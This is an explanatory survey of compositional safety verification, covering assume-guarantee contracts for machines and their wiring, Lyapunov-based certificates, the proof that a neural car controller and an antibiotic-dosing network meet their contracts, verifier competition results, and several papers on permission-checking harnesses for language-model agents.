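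Banu mainly claims that certificates survive when a compiler translates a harness from one software framework to another. After each translation, a program checks that the certificate is still present, has the same parameters, and still passes its own verification. The paper offers no new proof of the claim. Banu tested three kinds of certificate, one of which certifies that critical operations get served under any load. All three passed for five target frameworks, including two for which the translation rearranged the wiring. The check thus shows that the compiler copied the certificates and their parameters correctly, but gives little evidence about whether the translated system has the certified properties.

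Two further experiments ran actual models. In the first, a small model reviewed some code, a larger model scored the review 0.50, and the harness passed the job to the larger model because the score was below 0.6. The switch worked on this one task, but whether it happens at the right time depends on the judge. In a separate validation, the same small model scored 0.72 on the same task, which would not have triggered the switch. In the second experiment, two small models tried to fix ten software bugs, with and without the harness, and fixed none. All 40 attempts with the harness failed to produce a usable patch, which Banu attributes to the models' inability to write patches in the required format. Banu says that the certificates do not cover behavioural properties, such as whether an agent makes things up.

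*Mechanized Foundations of Structural Governance* (McCann, 2026), a paper from the software company Mashin, combines category theory with a substantial machine-checked proof. Its morphisms are programs that can only request outside actions, and a wrapper runs permission checks before carrying out each request. McCann proves in the proof checker Rocq that no outside action happens before a check, whatever the model replies. A program that acted after a refusal would also satisfy this property. The wrapper stops refused actions because it is defined to make the program loop forever after a refusal.

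The guarantee also requires the deployed software to match the mathematical model. McCann's team compared the two on more than 70,000 random inputs, fixed a bug found on the 188th, and ended with no mismatches. McCann says the theorem does not establish whether an output is correct.

The same paper argues, without a machine-checked proof, that an opaque component is mathematically necessary for tasks that need judgment. The argument relies on Rice's theorem, under which no single method can decide, for every program, whether it has a given behaviour. The theorem doesn't rule out proving that a particular program or network has the behaviour, so the paper's conclusion does not follow.

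### Three layers with probabilities

In their May 2026 position paper, *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, Bensalem, Dong and colleagues want to go beyond control over wiring and guarantee that an agent acts safely, with a stated probability for each guarantee.

The paper's example is a care-home robot that a caregiver asks to visit three rooms, bring water if needed and leave resting residents alone. The first layer checks the language model's plan against the instruction and the home's rules. The second uses sensor data to decide whether the robot may act now, and blocks a visit to a room where a clinical procedure is under way. The third is a runtime monitor that limits speed and force and stops the robot if someone steps in front of it. Each layer's contract guarantees what the next layer assumes, and the paper combines the contracts'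 probabilities into a lower bound for the whole system.

The argument for several layers is that the necessary information arrives at different times. Someone checking the plan in advance cannot know who will be in the corridor later. This is a good argument against relying only on a filter for plans, but a less convincing one for requiring three separate layers, because one program could run throughout and make all three kinds of check. Bensalem and colleagues reply that such a program would contain the three layers implicitly, which makes the claim partly a matter of definition.

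The bounds are useful only once someone supplies the probabilities, and the paper gives just illustrative values. Standard methods for estimating them assume independent observations, but each step an agent takes depends on the earlier ones. If several layers use the same language model, one fault can make them all fail. Replacing the model means estimating the probabilities again.

Several other problems remain open. No one has a reliable way to turn informal intentions and policies into rules the first layer can check. Bensalem and colleagues would like guarantees to weaken gradually as conditions drift, but this requires a measure of how much two plans differ in meaning, and no such measure exists. The first layer checks instructions from one human but not messages from other agents, which may be mistaken or manipulative. Even if these problems were solved, the contracts would guarantee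 safety but not usefulness, because a layer that blocked every action could meet them.

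## How do contracts on the components yield a guarantee for the whole system?

A contract limits a component's outputs only while the component's inputs meet an assumption. In a larger system, most of those inputs come from other components, so someone has to show that the other components' outputs meet the assumption. Computer scientists call this way of combining contracts assume-guarantee reasoning.

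### From Pnueli to neural networks

Checking a system state by state quickly becomes impractical, since ten components with ten states each have ten billion joint states. In the mid-1980s, Amir Pnueli proposed a method that avoids listing the joint states. As Grumberg and Long explain in *Model Checking and Modular Verification* (1994), Pnueli wrote ⟨E⟩ M ⟨G⟩ to mean that any system that contains the program M and satisfies property E also satisfies property G. A typical proof establishes ⟨E⟩ M ⟨G⟩ and then ⟨true⟩ M′ ⟨E⟩, which means that another program M′ ensures E without any assumption. Together, M and M′ then ensure G. Grumberg and Long automated such proofs for Moore machines and used them to check the controller of a simple processor.

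Neither step requires M or M′ to be readable code. Păsăreanu, Gopinath and Yu (2018) apply the method to a car's emergency brake in *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components*. A network classifies camera images of traffic lights, and the contract for the brake and the vehicle is that the car stops within three seconds if the label is "red". If the network labels every image of a red light "red", the car stops at red lights. The contract they propose for the network covers only images close to known examples, so the conclusion holds only for those images.

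In Pnueli's two-step proof, M′ needs no assumption about M. The car in the crosswind does not fit this pattern, because its network is part of a loop. Proofs about such loops need a rule that lets each component rely on the other.

### Certified machines and certified wiring

Capucci and Myers give such a rule for systems described as lenses. For a Moore machine, one chooses a condition φ that picks out the safe states, an assumption α about inputs, and a guarantee γ about outputs. The machine is certified if two implications hold for every state s and input a:

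φ(s) and α(a) ⇒ φ(update(s, a))

φ(s) ⇒ γ(view(s))

The first means that a safe state and an input that meets the assumption always lead to another safe state. The second means that every safe state produces an output that meets the guarantee. If the machine starts in a safe state and all its inputs meet the assumption, by induction it stays safe. For a machine with several possible next states, φ has to hold for all of them.

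Both implications concern a single step, which makes them much easier to check than a statement about the whole future. But φ usually has to be stronger than the property the engineer cares about. For example, a car in the middle of the road with a sideways velocity of 10 is on the road now, but if there is no wind it will be at position 10 after one step, whatever the network does. A usable φ therefore has to restrict more than the car's position.

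The wiring needs a check of its own. Let α₁ and γ₁ be the combined assumptions and guarantees of the inner boxes, and α₂ and γ₂ those of the whole. The wiring lens is certified if, for all inner outputs o and outside inputs a,

γ₁(o) and α₂(a) ⇒ α₁(backward(o, a))

γ₁(o) ⇒ γ₂(forward(o))

What the wires deliver to each box must meet that box's assumptions, and what they deliver to the outside must meet the outer guarantee. These conditions do not depend on what is inside the boxes, so an engineer can check the wiring before anyone has built the components.

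### The composition rule

If the wiring and every box are certified, then the composite is certified with assumption α₂ and guarantee γ₂. Its safe states are those in which every box is in a safe state.

The proof follows one step of the system. Suppose every box is in a safe state and the outside input meets α₂. The boxes' outputs then meet γ₁, because safe states produce guaranteed outputs. By the wiring check, the boxes' inputs meet α₁, so each box's next state is also safe. The second half of the wiring check covers the output to the outside.

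For the cascade, where the first box feeds the second, three conditions are sufficient. The outer assumption must imply the first box's assumption. The outer assumption and the first box's guarantee must together imply the second box's assumption. The two boxes' guarantees must together imply the outer guarantee.

Capucci and Myers obtain the rule by changing the category. An object of the new category is a set X with a condition P on its elements. A morphism from (X, P) to (Y, Q) is a function f for which P(x) implies Q(f(x)). Two such functions in a row make another, and placing two objects side by side joins their conditions with "and". A lens in this category has the maps

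forward: (O₁, γ₁) → (O₂, γ₂)

backward: (O₁ × A₂, γ₁ and α₂) → (A₁, α₁)

These two functions are morphisms exactly when the two wiring implications hold. Likewise, view and update are morphisms exactly when the machine is certified. A certified machine is therefore an ordinary Moore machine built from sets that carry a condition. It composes with certified wiring by the same formula as before, and the result is automatically certified.

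### Two machines in a loop

Consider two machines that each emit their state and receive the other's:

x′ = 0.5x + ky

y′ = 0.5y + kx

The positive number k is the strength of the connection. With an input of 0, each machine halves its state at every step, so each is stable alone. Each also has a contract for every k. If its state starts within 1 of zero and its input stays within 0.5/k of zero, its state stays within 1 of zero, because each of the two terms contributes at most 0.5 to the new state.

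The system has no outside input, so the wiring check reduces to whether outputs within 1 are always within 0.5/k.

| k | Largest permitted input | Largest guaranteed output | Wiring check | Both states after 10 steps, starting from 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1.25 | 1 | passes | 0.35 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | passes | 1 |
| 0.6 | 0.83 | 1 | fails | 2.59 |

Each step multiplies the sum x + y by 0.5 + k. At k = 0.6 the factor is 1.1, so the joined system diverges even though both parts are stable. At k = 0.5 the states stay within 1, which is all the certificate guarantees, but they never return to zero.

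Changing the limits would not make the contracts fit together when k = 0.6. If x must stay within X and y within Y, the contracts fit together only if kY ≤ 0.5X and kX ≤ 0.5Y. Multiplying these inequalities gives k ≤ 0.5.

A stable system can fail the check. Suppose the second machine subtracts its input, so that x′ = 0.5x + 0.6y and y′ = 0.5y − 0.6x. The limits bound only the sizes of x and y, not their signs, so again no choice of X and Y passes. But each step now multiplies x² + y² by 0.61, so both states shrink to zero. A disc is a safe region for this system, but separate limits on x and y can only describe a rectangle. The contracts leave out how the two states are related, just as separate descriptions of two wires leave out that the wires always carry equal values.

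Stable parts can also form an unstable whole without a loop. Mironchenko (2024), in *Input-to-state stability meets small-gain theory*, gives this example in continuous time, where a dot marks a rate of change:

ẋ₁ = −x₁ + x₂x₁²

ẋ₂ = −x₂

The second part has no input and decays to zero, and the first part also decays to zero if x₂ is 0. Yet if both start at 2, x₁ becomes infinite after about 0.35 units of time, before x₂ has decayed enough to prevent it. Stability without input does not determine how a component responds to input, so a contract has to specify this. Here, the contract is that x₁ stays between −1 and 1 if it starts there and x₂ stays in the same range. The contract does not apply when both start at 2, because that violates both conditions.

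### A network in the loop

Now let a neural network h replace the term ky in the first machine, and set k = 0.4 in the second:

x′ = 0.5x + h(y)

y′ = 0.5y + 0.4x

The network's contract is that |h(y)| ≤ 0.5 whenever |y| ≤ 1. If the states satisfy |x| ≤ 1 and |y| ≤ 1, then |x′| ≤ 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 and |y′| ≤ 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9. Both machines are certified and the wiring check passes, so |x| and |y| never exceed 1 if both start at or below 1.

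The proof uses no other fact about h, so it still holds if the network returns 0.5 for every positive input and −0.5 for every other input. If both states then start at 1, x stays at 1 and y settles at 0.8, so the system is safe but does not return to zero. The proof also holds if the network returns 1,000 for an input of 1.2, because y never reaches 1.2 from a permitted start. If y did start at 1.2, the certificate would not apply.

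A network without memory can also be part of the wiring, since the backward map of a lens may be any function. Let the first machine be x′ = 0.5x + i, with the assumption that |i| ≤ 0.5, and let the wiring compute i = h(y). The wiring check then requires |h(y)| ≤ 0.5 whenever |y| ≤ 1, which is the network's contract again and still has to be proved. Daggitt and colleagues derive the contract from the property they want for the whole system, then leave the proof about the network to a separate program.

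### Why the loop is not circular

The argument looks circular, because the limit on x depends on the limit on y and vice versa. Abadi and Lamport (1995), in *Conjoining Specifications*, use a small example to show when such reasoning is valid. Two processes each hold a number, initially 0, and repeatedly copy the other's number. Each process satisfies the contract that its number is always 0 if the other's is always 0, and we can correctly conclude that both numbers are always 0. Each process also satisfies the contract that its number eventually becomes 1 if the other's does. The same reasoning would then imply that both numbers eventually become 1, which is false because neither ever changes.

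A process can violate "always 0" only at a particular moment. The first process to do so would change its number while the other's was still 0, and its contract rules that out. A process that violates "eventually 1" does not do so at any particular moment, so there is no first violation and the same argument does not apply. Abadi and Lamport call a property a safety property if it can fail only at some particular moment. Properties that require something to happen eventually are called liveness properties.

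This argument needs a delay between input and output, which Moore machines have. The implication φ(s) ⇒ γ(view(s)) does not mention the current input. The outputs at each step are within their limits because the states are, and the states are within their limits because the inputs at the previous step were. The reasoning therefore goes back step by step to the initial states. Without a delay, it would fail. For example, if two boxes instantly copy each other, each emits 0 whenever the other does, but it would be equally consistent for both to emit 1.

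Induction over time is an old justification for such rules. *Modular Control Plane Verification via Temporal Invariants* (2022), a paper about checking computer networks, traces it to 1981 work by Misra and Chandy. In *An assume-guarantee rule for checking simulation*, Henzinger, Qadeer and colleagues justify a circular rule by induction over trees of possible runs. Their rule is for showing that a simpler system can match every step of a more detailed one.

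Continuous time requires more care because there is no next step. Suppose that ẋ = √y and ẏ = √x, with both starting at 0. If y stays at 0, so does x, and vice versa. Yet x = y = t²/4 also solves both equations, and it is nonzero at every moment after the start, so there is no first moment of violation. *Contract-Based Design for Hybrid Dynamical Systems and Invariance Properties* (2024) covers systems that mix continuous motion with sudden jumps. It shows that ordinary contracts are enough for cascades but generally not for feedback, and introduces a stronger kind of contract for loops. In their continuous version, Capucci and Myers require the rate of change to be Lipschitz in the input, meaning that it changes at most in proportion to changes in the input, which excludes the square roots.

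### The substitution rule

The second rule transfers a certificate from one system to another. Libkind and Myers stress that a theory of systems needs maps between systems as well as ways to join them. A map from a detailed machine to a simpler one translates inputs, outputs and states, taking each detailed state s to a simpler state σ(s). Taking a step and then translating must give the same state as translating and then taking a step.

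If the simpler machine is certified with φ as its condition for safe states, then the detailed machine is certified with φ(σ(s)) as its condition. The assumption and guarantee carry over through the translations of inputs and outputs. This works because the simpler machine's next state is the translation of the detailed machine's next state, so if one is safe, the other is too.

For example, let σ(x, y) = x + y for the two linear machines with k = 0.4. The sum z = x + y follows z′ = 0.9z, so if |z| ≤ 1 at the start, it remains so. Substituting x + y for z shows that the pair of machines also preserves |x + y| ≤ 1, and the proof needs no separate contracts for x and y.

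With the network in the loop, this translation works only if h(y) equals 0.4y plus a constant, because otherwise the next sum depends on x and y separately. The composition rule required only an inequality about h, but this use of the substitution rule requires an exact equation, which a trained network is unlikely to satisfy. Substitution is easier when the simpler machine leaves out everything the network affects. In the crosswind example, keeping only the wind speed is a valid translation for every f, so any certificate for the wind alone also holds for the whole car.

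A run of a machine is also a map to the machine from a clock that counts steps. The clock's only input is a tick, but the machine's assumption may hold at some steps and fail at others. Capucci and Myers therefore let an assumption depend on the current output (here the step number) as well as the input. This requires a slightly more general construction than lenses between sets with conditions.

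### Lyapunov functions and slack

Engineers often want a system to recover from disturbances as well as stay within limits. The standard evidence that it will recover is a Lyapunov function, which assigns each state a non-negative number, somewhat like an energy. This number is zero only at the equilibrium, the state where the system should come to rest, and it decreases as the system runs. For systems with inputs, the corresponding property is input-to-state stability, which Eduardo Sontag introduced in 1989. A system has this property if its distance from equilibrium is at most the sum of a term that fades with time and a term that depends on the size of the largest input.

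Mironchenko reports that, under mild conditions, a system has this property exactly when it has a suitable Lyapunov function. But there is no general method for finding one when the equations are nonlinear, and the search is rarely feasible for large systems. Building the system's function from the Lyapunov functions of its components is therefore attractive.

To do this, Capucci and Myers replace the true-or-false conditions with functions whose values are small near equilibrium. Implication becomes ≥, and "and" becomes addition. A system with Lyapunov function φ is certified if

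α(a) ≥ (rate of change of φ) + φ(x) − λ(φ(x))

φ(x) ≥ γ(view(x))

The function λ is called the slack. If it is zero and there is no input, φ decays at a rate at least equal to its own size. A positive slack allows slower decay. To ensure that φ still decays, r − λ(r) must be 0 at r = 0 and increase without limit as r grows.

The wiring also has a slack, κ, and its check becomes

α₂(a) + κ(γ₁(o)) ≥ α₁(backward(o, a))

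γ₁(o) ≥ γ₂(forward(o))

Slacks add up when systems are composed, so each connection can use up some of the decay.

The paper's example connects two systems in sequence. The first has assumption α₁ and guarantee γ₁, and sends its output m to the second, which has assumption α₂ and guarantee γ₂. One chooses κ so that κ(γ₁(m)) ≥ α₂(m). (The paper prints α₁ here, but its proof requires α₂.) The combined system then has assumption α₁ and guarantee γ₂. Its slack is κ plus the slacks of the two components, and this total must be small enough that some decay remains.

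A numerical example is the pair ẋ = −x + a and ẏ = −y + 2x. The Lyapunov function x² for the first system changes at the rate −2x² + 2xa, which is at most a² − x², so the first system is certified with α₁(a) = a² and no slack. A similar calculation with y² gives α₂(m) = 4m² for the second system. The connection then requires a slack of 4r, but r − 4r is negative, so the check fails.

The system itself is stable, and replacing y² with y²/8 solves the problem. α₂(m) is then m²/2, and the connection needs a slack of only r/2, which leaves r/2. The sum V = x² + y²/8 is a Lyapunov function for the whole system, and its rate of change is at most a² − V/2. If the input stays within 1 of zero, V settles to at most 2, so |y| settles to at most 4. The true limit on |y| is 2, so the certificate is valid but loose.

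A network h(x) could replace the term 2x without changing the rest of the proof if |h(x)| ≤ 2|x| for every x. This contract is strict near equilibrium because it requires h(0) to be exactly 0, so a network that returns 0.01 there violates it. One can treat the 0.01 as an additional outside disturbance, but then the guarantee is only that the system settles near zero.

Changing the scale does not help in a loop. If ẋ = −x + cy and ẏ = −y + cx, with c positive, the sum x² + y² needs a slack of c²r. This leaves some decay only if c is less than 1, and the system itself stops settling at c = 1. Giving y² less weight reduces the slack needed for the effect of x on y but increases the slack needed for the effect of y on x.

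Control theorists know this limit as a small-gain condition. A component's gain describes how large its state can remain in response to an input of a given size. Mironchenko presents a theorem that two input-to-state stable systems form a stable loop if passing through both gains shrinks a signal by some margin. In the earlier discrete example, each machine's gain is 2k, so one trip around the loop multiplies a signal by at most 4k², which is 0.64 at k = 0.4 and 1.44 at k = 0.6.

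### What the method leaves to do

Capucci and Myers's general framework covers only the safety of states, so it cannot yet express, for example, that every request eventually gets an answer. They plan to add such properties by joining the system to an automaton that tracks the property, then finding a Lyapunov-like function for the combination. The Lyapunov version is also not a direct instance of their general construction, so they had to build its category separately.

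They have not implemented the method either, and leave practical tools to future work. A related framework for programs is more developed. In *Compositional Program Verification with Polynomial Functors in Dependent Type Theory*, Aberlé (2026) gives each program module a precondition on its inputs and a postcondition on its outputs. The main theorem is that proofs about the modules combine along a wiring diagram in the same way as the modules themselves. Aberlé formalised the whole framework in the proof assistant Agda and used it to verify a small program that joins two lists. The diagrams are trees of modules that call one another, so they contain no feedback loops like those above.

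Neither framework supplies the contracts. Păsăreanu and colleagues say that the main challenge of the approach is finding suitable assumptions and guarantees, which people typically have to do by hand. Researchers first automated this work for finite-state systems, and have since made progress on probabilistic systems and on systems that mix continuous motion with discrete steps.

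## Can a trained network be proved to meet its contract?

A program can often prove that a small network with few inputs, such as the car's, meets its contract for every permitted input, even though nobody can interpret the weights. Someone also has to prove, with different tools, that the contract makes the whole system safe.

### Splitting the proof in two

Daggitt and colleagues write the whole system as W(S(N)), where N is the network, S is the conventional software around it and W is the model of the world. To prove a safety property Φ of the whole, they look for a property ψ of the network for which they can prove both of these statements:

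ψ(N)

for every function f, ψ(f) ⇒ Φ(W(S(f)))

The statement ψ(N) is about one particular network. The car appears only in the statement about every f, which doesn't involve any weights. Putting N in place of f then gives Φ(W(S(N))).

The split lets each proof use suitable software. A network verifier can do arithmetic on millions of weights, but it usually accepts only simple inequalities between a network's inputs and outputs. A proof assistant such as Rocq or Agda can use induction to prove claims about an unlimited future, but it handles large networks poorly. Daggitt and colleagues reported in 2024 that the largest network anyone had verified entirely inside a proof assistant had a few hundred neurons.

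Some tools avoid the split by computing, step by step, every state that the car and its network could reach together. They run automatically, but their guarantees rarely cover more than a few hundred steps. Daggitt and colleagues say that such tools would not help prove that the car stays on the road forever.

### Why the contract keeps the car on the road

The car's contract ψ applies whenever the current reading s′ and the previous reading s both lie between −3.25 and 3.25. It then requires

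|f(s′, s) + 2s′ − s| < 1.25

The output must be within 1.25 of the target −2s′ + s. If the current reading is 1.0 and the previous one was 0.5, the target is −1.5 and the output must lie between −2.75 and −0.25, so the network that always returns 0 fails.

The target is the sum of two corrections. The term −s′ sends the car back to the middle, and −(s′ − s) cancels its last movement. That movement was v + w′, the car's own velocity plus the wind speed, so the network can cancel their combined effect without using either value separately.

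To see that this is enough, let p, p′ and p″ be three successive positions. Let e and e′ be the sensor errors at p and p′, d″ the latest shift in the wind, and r the network's deviation from the target. The equations of motion give

p″ = p′ + v′ + w″ = p′ + v + f(s′, s) + w′ + d″

Since v + w′ = p′ − p, this becomes

p″ = 2p′ − p + f(s′, s) + d″

Now substitute f(s′, s) = −2s′ + s + r, s′ = p′ + e′ and s = p + e:

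p″ = d″ − 2e′ + e + r

The old positions, the velocity and the wind speed all cancel, so the next position is a sum of errors. The wind contributes at most 1, the two sensor errors at most 0.75 together, and the network less than 1.25. The car is therefore less than 3 from the middle. The contract's bound of 1.25 is the road's half-width of 3 minus the 1.75 allowed for the wind and the sensor.

The contract applies only while the readings stay within 3.25 of zero, so the proof needs induction. The car starts at 0, and after one step it is at most 1 from the middle. Whenever two successive positions are within 3 of the middle, their readings are within 3.25 of zero. The contract then applies, so the next position is also within 3 of the middle. The car therefore stays on the road at every step, however fast the wind becomes.

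The same proof fits the composition rule for certified machines, with these conditions for a safe state:

|p| < 3, |s − p| ≤ 0.25 and |p + v + w| < 2

The condition on p + v + w excludes the earlier case of a car with a sideways velocity of 10.

Meeting the contract is sufficient for safety but not necessary. In the earlier example with a first gust of 1 and a reading of 1.2, any output between −4 and 0 kept the car on the road for another step, but the contract allows only outputs between −3.65 and −1.15. A network that violates ψ may still be safe, but this proof does not cover it.

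### Proving the contract for a small network

Testing cannot establish ψ, because there are infinitely many pairs of readings. A network verifier instead calculates with whole ranges of inputs. These programs mostly handle networks that alternate weighted sums with a simple nonlinear function, usually ReLU, which returns max(x, 0).

A network with two ReLUs is enough to show the method. Let z = s − 2s′, which is the target, and suppose that training has produced

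f(s′, s) = 0.9·max(z, 0) − 1.1·max(−z, 0)

This network's output is 10% too small for positive targets and 10% too large in magnitude for negative ones. The verifier has to show that f − z always lies between −1.25 and 1.25.

The simplest method is to pass intervals through the network. Both readings lie between −3.25 and 3.25, so z lies between −9.75 and 9.75, and each ReLU's output lies between 0 and 9.75. The output f then lies between −10.725 and 8.775, so f − z lies between −20.475 and 18.525. These bounds are correct but far too wide, because the calculation treats z and the two ReLUs as independent, although the two ReLUs are never both positive.

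A better method bounds each ReLU by straight lines instead of constants. On this range, max(z, 0) lies between 0.5z and 0.5z + 4.875, and max(−z, 0) lies between −0.5z and −0.5z + 4.875. Substituting these lines puts f between z − 5.3625 and z + 4.3875. The z's now cancel, so f − z lies between about −5.4 and 4.4. This interval is much narrower but still too wide to prove the contract.

The verifier therefore splits the problem into cases:

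- If z ≥ 0, then f = 0.9z, so f − z = −0.1z, which lies between −0.975 and 0.
- If z ≤ 0, then f = 1.1z, so f − z = 0.1z, which also lies between −0.975 and 0.

The deviation never exceeds 0.975, so the network satisfies ψ and the car is safe. The following shows how the car now behaves with perfect sensor readings and the same steady gusts that blew it off the road when the network always returned 0.

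| Step | Wind speed | Position | Network output | New sideways velocity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | −2.2 | −2.2 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.8 | −0.66 | −2.86 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.94 | −1.19 | −4.05 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.89 | −0.93 | −4.98 |

If training had produced 1.2 instead of 1.1, the deviation would reach −1.95 when the current reading is 3.25 and the previous one is −3.25. The verifier would then return those two readings as a counterexample.

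Real verifiers use a method called branch and bound. They compute bounds, stop if the bounds prove the property, and otherwise split the problem and repeat the process with tighter bounds for each part. A verifier can split on the sign of a ReLU's input, as above, or divide the range of the network's inputs into smaller boxes. For the two-ReLU network, plain intervals are enough to prove the property if the verifier divides the range of readings into 16,900 squares of side 0.05.

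### Joining the two proofs

In *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024), Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer already obtained guarantees with no time limit by joining two proofs by hand. They used KeYmaera X, a theorem prover that handles continuous motion, for the physical system and NCubeV, a verifier that accepts polynomial as well as linear constraints, for the network.

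When people join proofs by hand, a mismatch is easy to introduce, because the network and the theorem about the surrounding system often use different units. In the 2024 version of the example by Daggitt and colleagues, the network receives each reading x as (x + 4)/8, so that inputs between −4 and 4 become numbers between 0 and 1. If x₀ and x₁ are the rescaled current and previous readings and y is the output, the contract becomes

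2.75 < y + 16x₀ − 8x₁ < 5.25

for x₀ and x₁ between 0.09375 and 0.90625. An engineer who made a slip in this conversion could prove the wrong property without noticing. With Vehicle, the engineer writes the contract once, in metres. Vehicle converts it into two searches for a violation, one above the upper limit and one below the lower, and passes them to a network verifier called Marabou. If Marabou finds a violation, Vehicle converts it back into metres.

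Vehicle originally exported contracts only to Agda. Daggitt and colleagues have since added Rocq, Imandra and another proof assistant, Isabelle/HOL, and have proved the car safe in all four. Each prover required between 720 and 981 lines of code in Vehicle's compiler and a small library in the prover itself. Vehicle's connections to training software and network verifiers take up about 64,000 lines, which is a strong reason to share them between provers. The choice of prover matters because their mathematical libraries differ. For example, Agda's standard library has no real numbers, so the Agda version of the car uses fractions.

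The proof assistant does not check the network itself. Agda, Rocq and Imandra receive an unspecified function with an axiom that it satisfies ψ, while Isabelle/HOL receives ψ as an explicit assumption. The final theorem therefore depends on Vehicle and Marabou having no relevant bugs. A 2024 machine-checked proof by Daggitt and colleagues shows that Vehicle translates contracts correctly for the verifier, but it does not cover the export to proof assistants. The 2026 paper gives a short written argument for that step, which assumes that several parts of the compiler work correctly. It would be better if Marabou supplied a certificate that the proof assistant could check. Imandra already has a checker for such certificates, but Vehicle does not use it yet.

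The split saves work when engineers retrain the network. The theorem about the car holds for every f that satisfies ψ, so they only have to prove ψ again for the new weights. Vehicle stores a fingerprint of the network file it verified. Agda and Rocq can check this record, and they no longer accept the proof if the file changes.

Changing the car may change the contract. If the sensor error could reach 0.3, the wind and the sensor would use up 1.9 of the 3 units, so the network's deviation would have to stay below 1.1 for readings up to 3.3. The two-ReLU network would still pass, because its largest deviation on that range is 0.99.

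### A device that doses an antibiotic

The car's proof needs only addition and induction over steps. Daggitt and colleagues tested the method on a continuous system by modelling a device that gives a patient repeated doses of the antibiotic vancomycin. The network receives the drug's concentration in the patient's blood and the patient's temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight, and returns the next dose. The safety property is that the concentration never exceeds a fixed limit.

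In their model, a dose D adds the following concentration after time t:

C(D, t) = D·kₐ / (V(kₐ − kₑ)) · (e^(−kₑt) − e^(−kₐt))

Here V is the volume of blood, kₐ is the rate at which the body absorbs the drug, and kₑ is the rate at which it eliminates the drug. The added concentration rises to a peak and then falls. The device must wait at least until this peak before giving another dose, and by then the contributions of all earlier doses are falling. The contract can therefore simply require that the present concentration plus the peak of the new dose not exceed the limit. Induction on the number of doses then proves that the concentration stays within the limit at every moment, including between doses.

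The paper's example uses kₐ = 4.5, kₑ = 3.5, V = 10 and a concentration limit of 30. With these values, the effect of a dose peaks after about 0.25 units of time, when it adds about 0.0415 to the concentration per unit of drug. If the current concentration is 20, the contract allows a dose of about 240.

Marabou cannot calculate with exponentials, so the version of the contract it checks uses fractions slightly above and below their true values. The Rocq proof then shows that the true values lie between these fractions. Marabou verified the network, which has two hidden layers of 128 and 64 neurons and about 9,100 weights in total. The Rocq proof is about 1,200 lines long and uses about 200 definitions and lemmas from existing libraries. As far as Daggitt and colleagues know, nobody had previously proved such a guarantee for a continuous system with a neural controller in a general-purpose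 proof assistant.

In the published version, the properties exported to Rocq do not quite imply ψ. The contract had to be adapted because of how Marabou handles strict inequalities. The exported file requires every dose to be greater than 0, but limits doses only to less than 0.001 when the concentration is above 29.7. If the concentration is exactly 30, any positive dose breaks the original contract. The excess is at most about 0.00004, which is medically irrelevant, and a slightly lower limit in the contract would remove it.

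The guarantee also covers only overdoses. A network that always prescribed 0.0005 units would satisfy the contract and leave the infection untreated. The paper's network was trained on simulated data to show that some network can meet the contract, not to show that this one treats patients well.

### What today's verifiers can handle

Verification is hard even in principle. Păsăreanu and colleagues note that it is NP-complete even for simple networks, so a method that was fast for every network would also give fast methods for thousands of other problems that have no known fast method. For example, a logical formula can be turned into a ReLU network that gives a certain output for some input exactly when some choice of true and false values satisfies the formula. A fast verifier could therefore quickly decide whether any such formula has a solution.

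The proof is difficult because there are so many cases. A network with 300 ReLUs has up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations of signs, or about 10⁹⁰. Good bounds eliminate most of these without individual checks, but the number eliminated depends on the network and the property.

An annual competition, VNN-COMP, measures how well verifiers work in practice. In each task, a tool is given a network and a property, and has to prove the property or find a counterexample within a time limit. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) reports that the winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 tasks in the main track, or 94%. α,β-CROWN combines straight-line bounds with branch and bound on graphics processors. Vibecheck, which researchers created in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, came second with 3,108.

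The winner's results on four sets of tasks show how much the kind of task matters.

| What the network does | Weights | Inputs | Proved | Refuted | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certifies that a controlled system is safe | 1,000–4,000 | 2–6 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Advises aircraft how to avoid a collision | 13,000 | 5 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Generates images of a vehicle ahead | 500,000–68 million | 5 | 8 | 12 | 1 |
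| Classifies small photographs | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 127 | 33 | 40 |

Networks for control usually have few inputs, and verifiers do well on them. The aircraft tasks once took between seconds and days, and some never finished. In 2026, three tools settled all 186 tasks, with a limit of about two minutes per task. The image generators are far larger than the photograph classifiers, but the verifier left a smaller share of their tasks undecided, probably because only five inputs vary. The comparison is not exact because the α,β-CROWN team, which proposed the photograph tasks, had left out the easiest ones.

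The properties also differ in scope. The car's contract covers every pair of readings that can occur on the road. A typical property of an image classifier is that its answer stays the same if each pixel of one particular photograph changes slightly. Proving this for 127 photographs doesn't prove it for the next one the camera takes.

The largest network in the 2025 competition (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*) was VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million weights, and it was still the largest in 2026. Some of its tasks change a single pixel while others allow changes to all 150,528 input values, so network size alone is a poor measure of progress. Time remains a constraint even for much smaller classifiers trained to be easier to verify. α,β-CROWN had 1,000 seconds for each of 60,000 questions about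 six such classifiers, and it ran out of time on 2,994 of them.

Verifiers also make mistakes. Ladner and colleagues count 94 answers from NeuralSAT, the fourth-placed tool, that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, and one such answer from the winner. They name proof certificates as a long-term goal of the competition. Such certificates would remove the need to trust the tools.

Rounding can also cause a property that barely holds in the proof to fail in practice, because many verifiers model the network with exact real numbers, whereas a computer running it rounds each result. The two-ReLU network's deviation stays 0.275 below the permitted 1.25, a margin far larger than the error ordinary rounding would add.

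### The distance to language models

Language models use transformers, which contain more complicated operations than ReLU. The competition's dedicated transformer tasks use two image classifiers with two or three layers and at most 76,000 weights, whereas language models can have billions. The designers kept the classifiers small because transformers are hard to verify. The classifiers label only about 60% of ordinary test images correctly. Ladner and colleagues cite a 2026 paper on methods for verifying large GPT models, but none of the benchmarks they describe contains a model that generates text.

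In one set of language tasks, a language model converts each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, and a separate network with about 4,000 weights sorts the lists into two classes. In one version, the small network recognises when a user is asking whether they are talking to a robot. The verifier checks that this network gives the right answer for every list in a box that contains known rewordings of a question. It does not check the language model, so a new rewording could fall outside the box and get the wrong answer.

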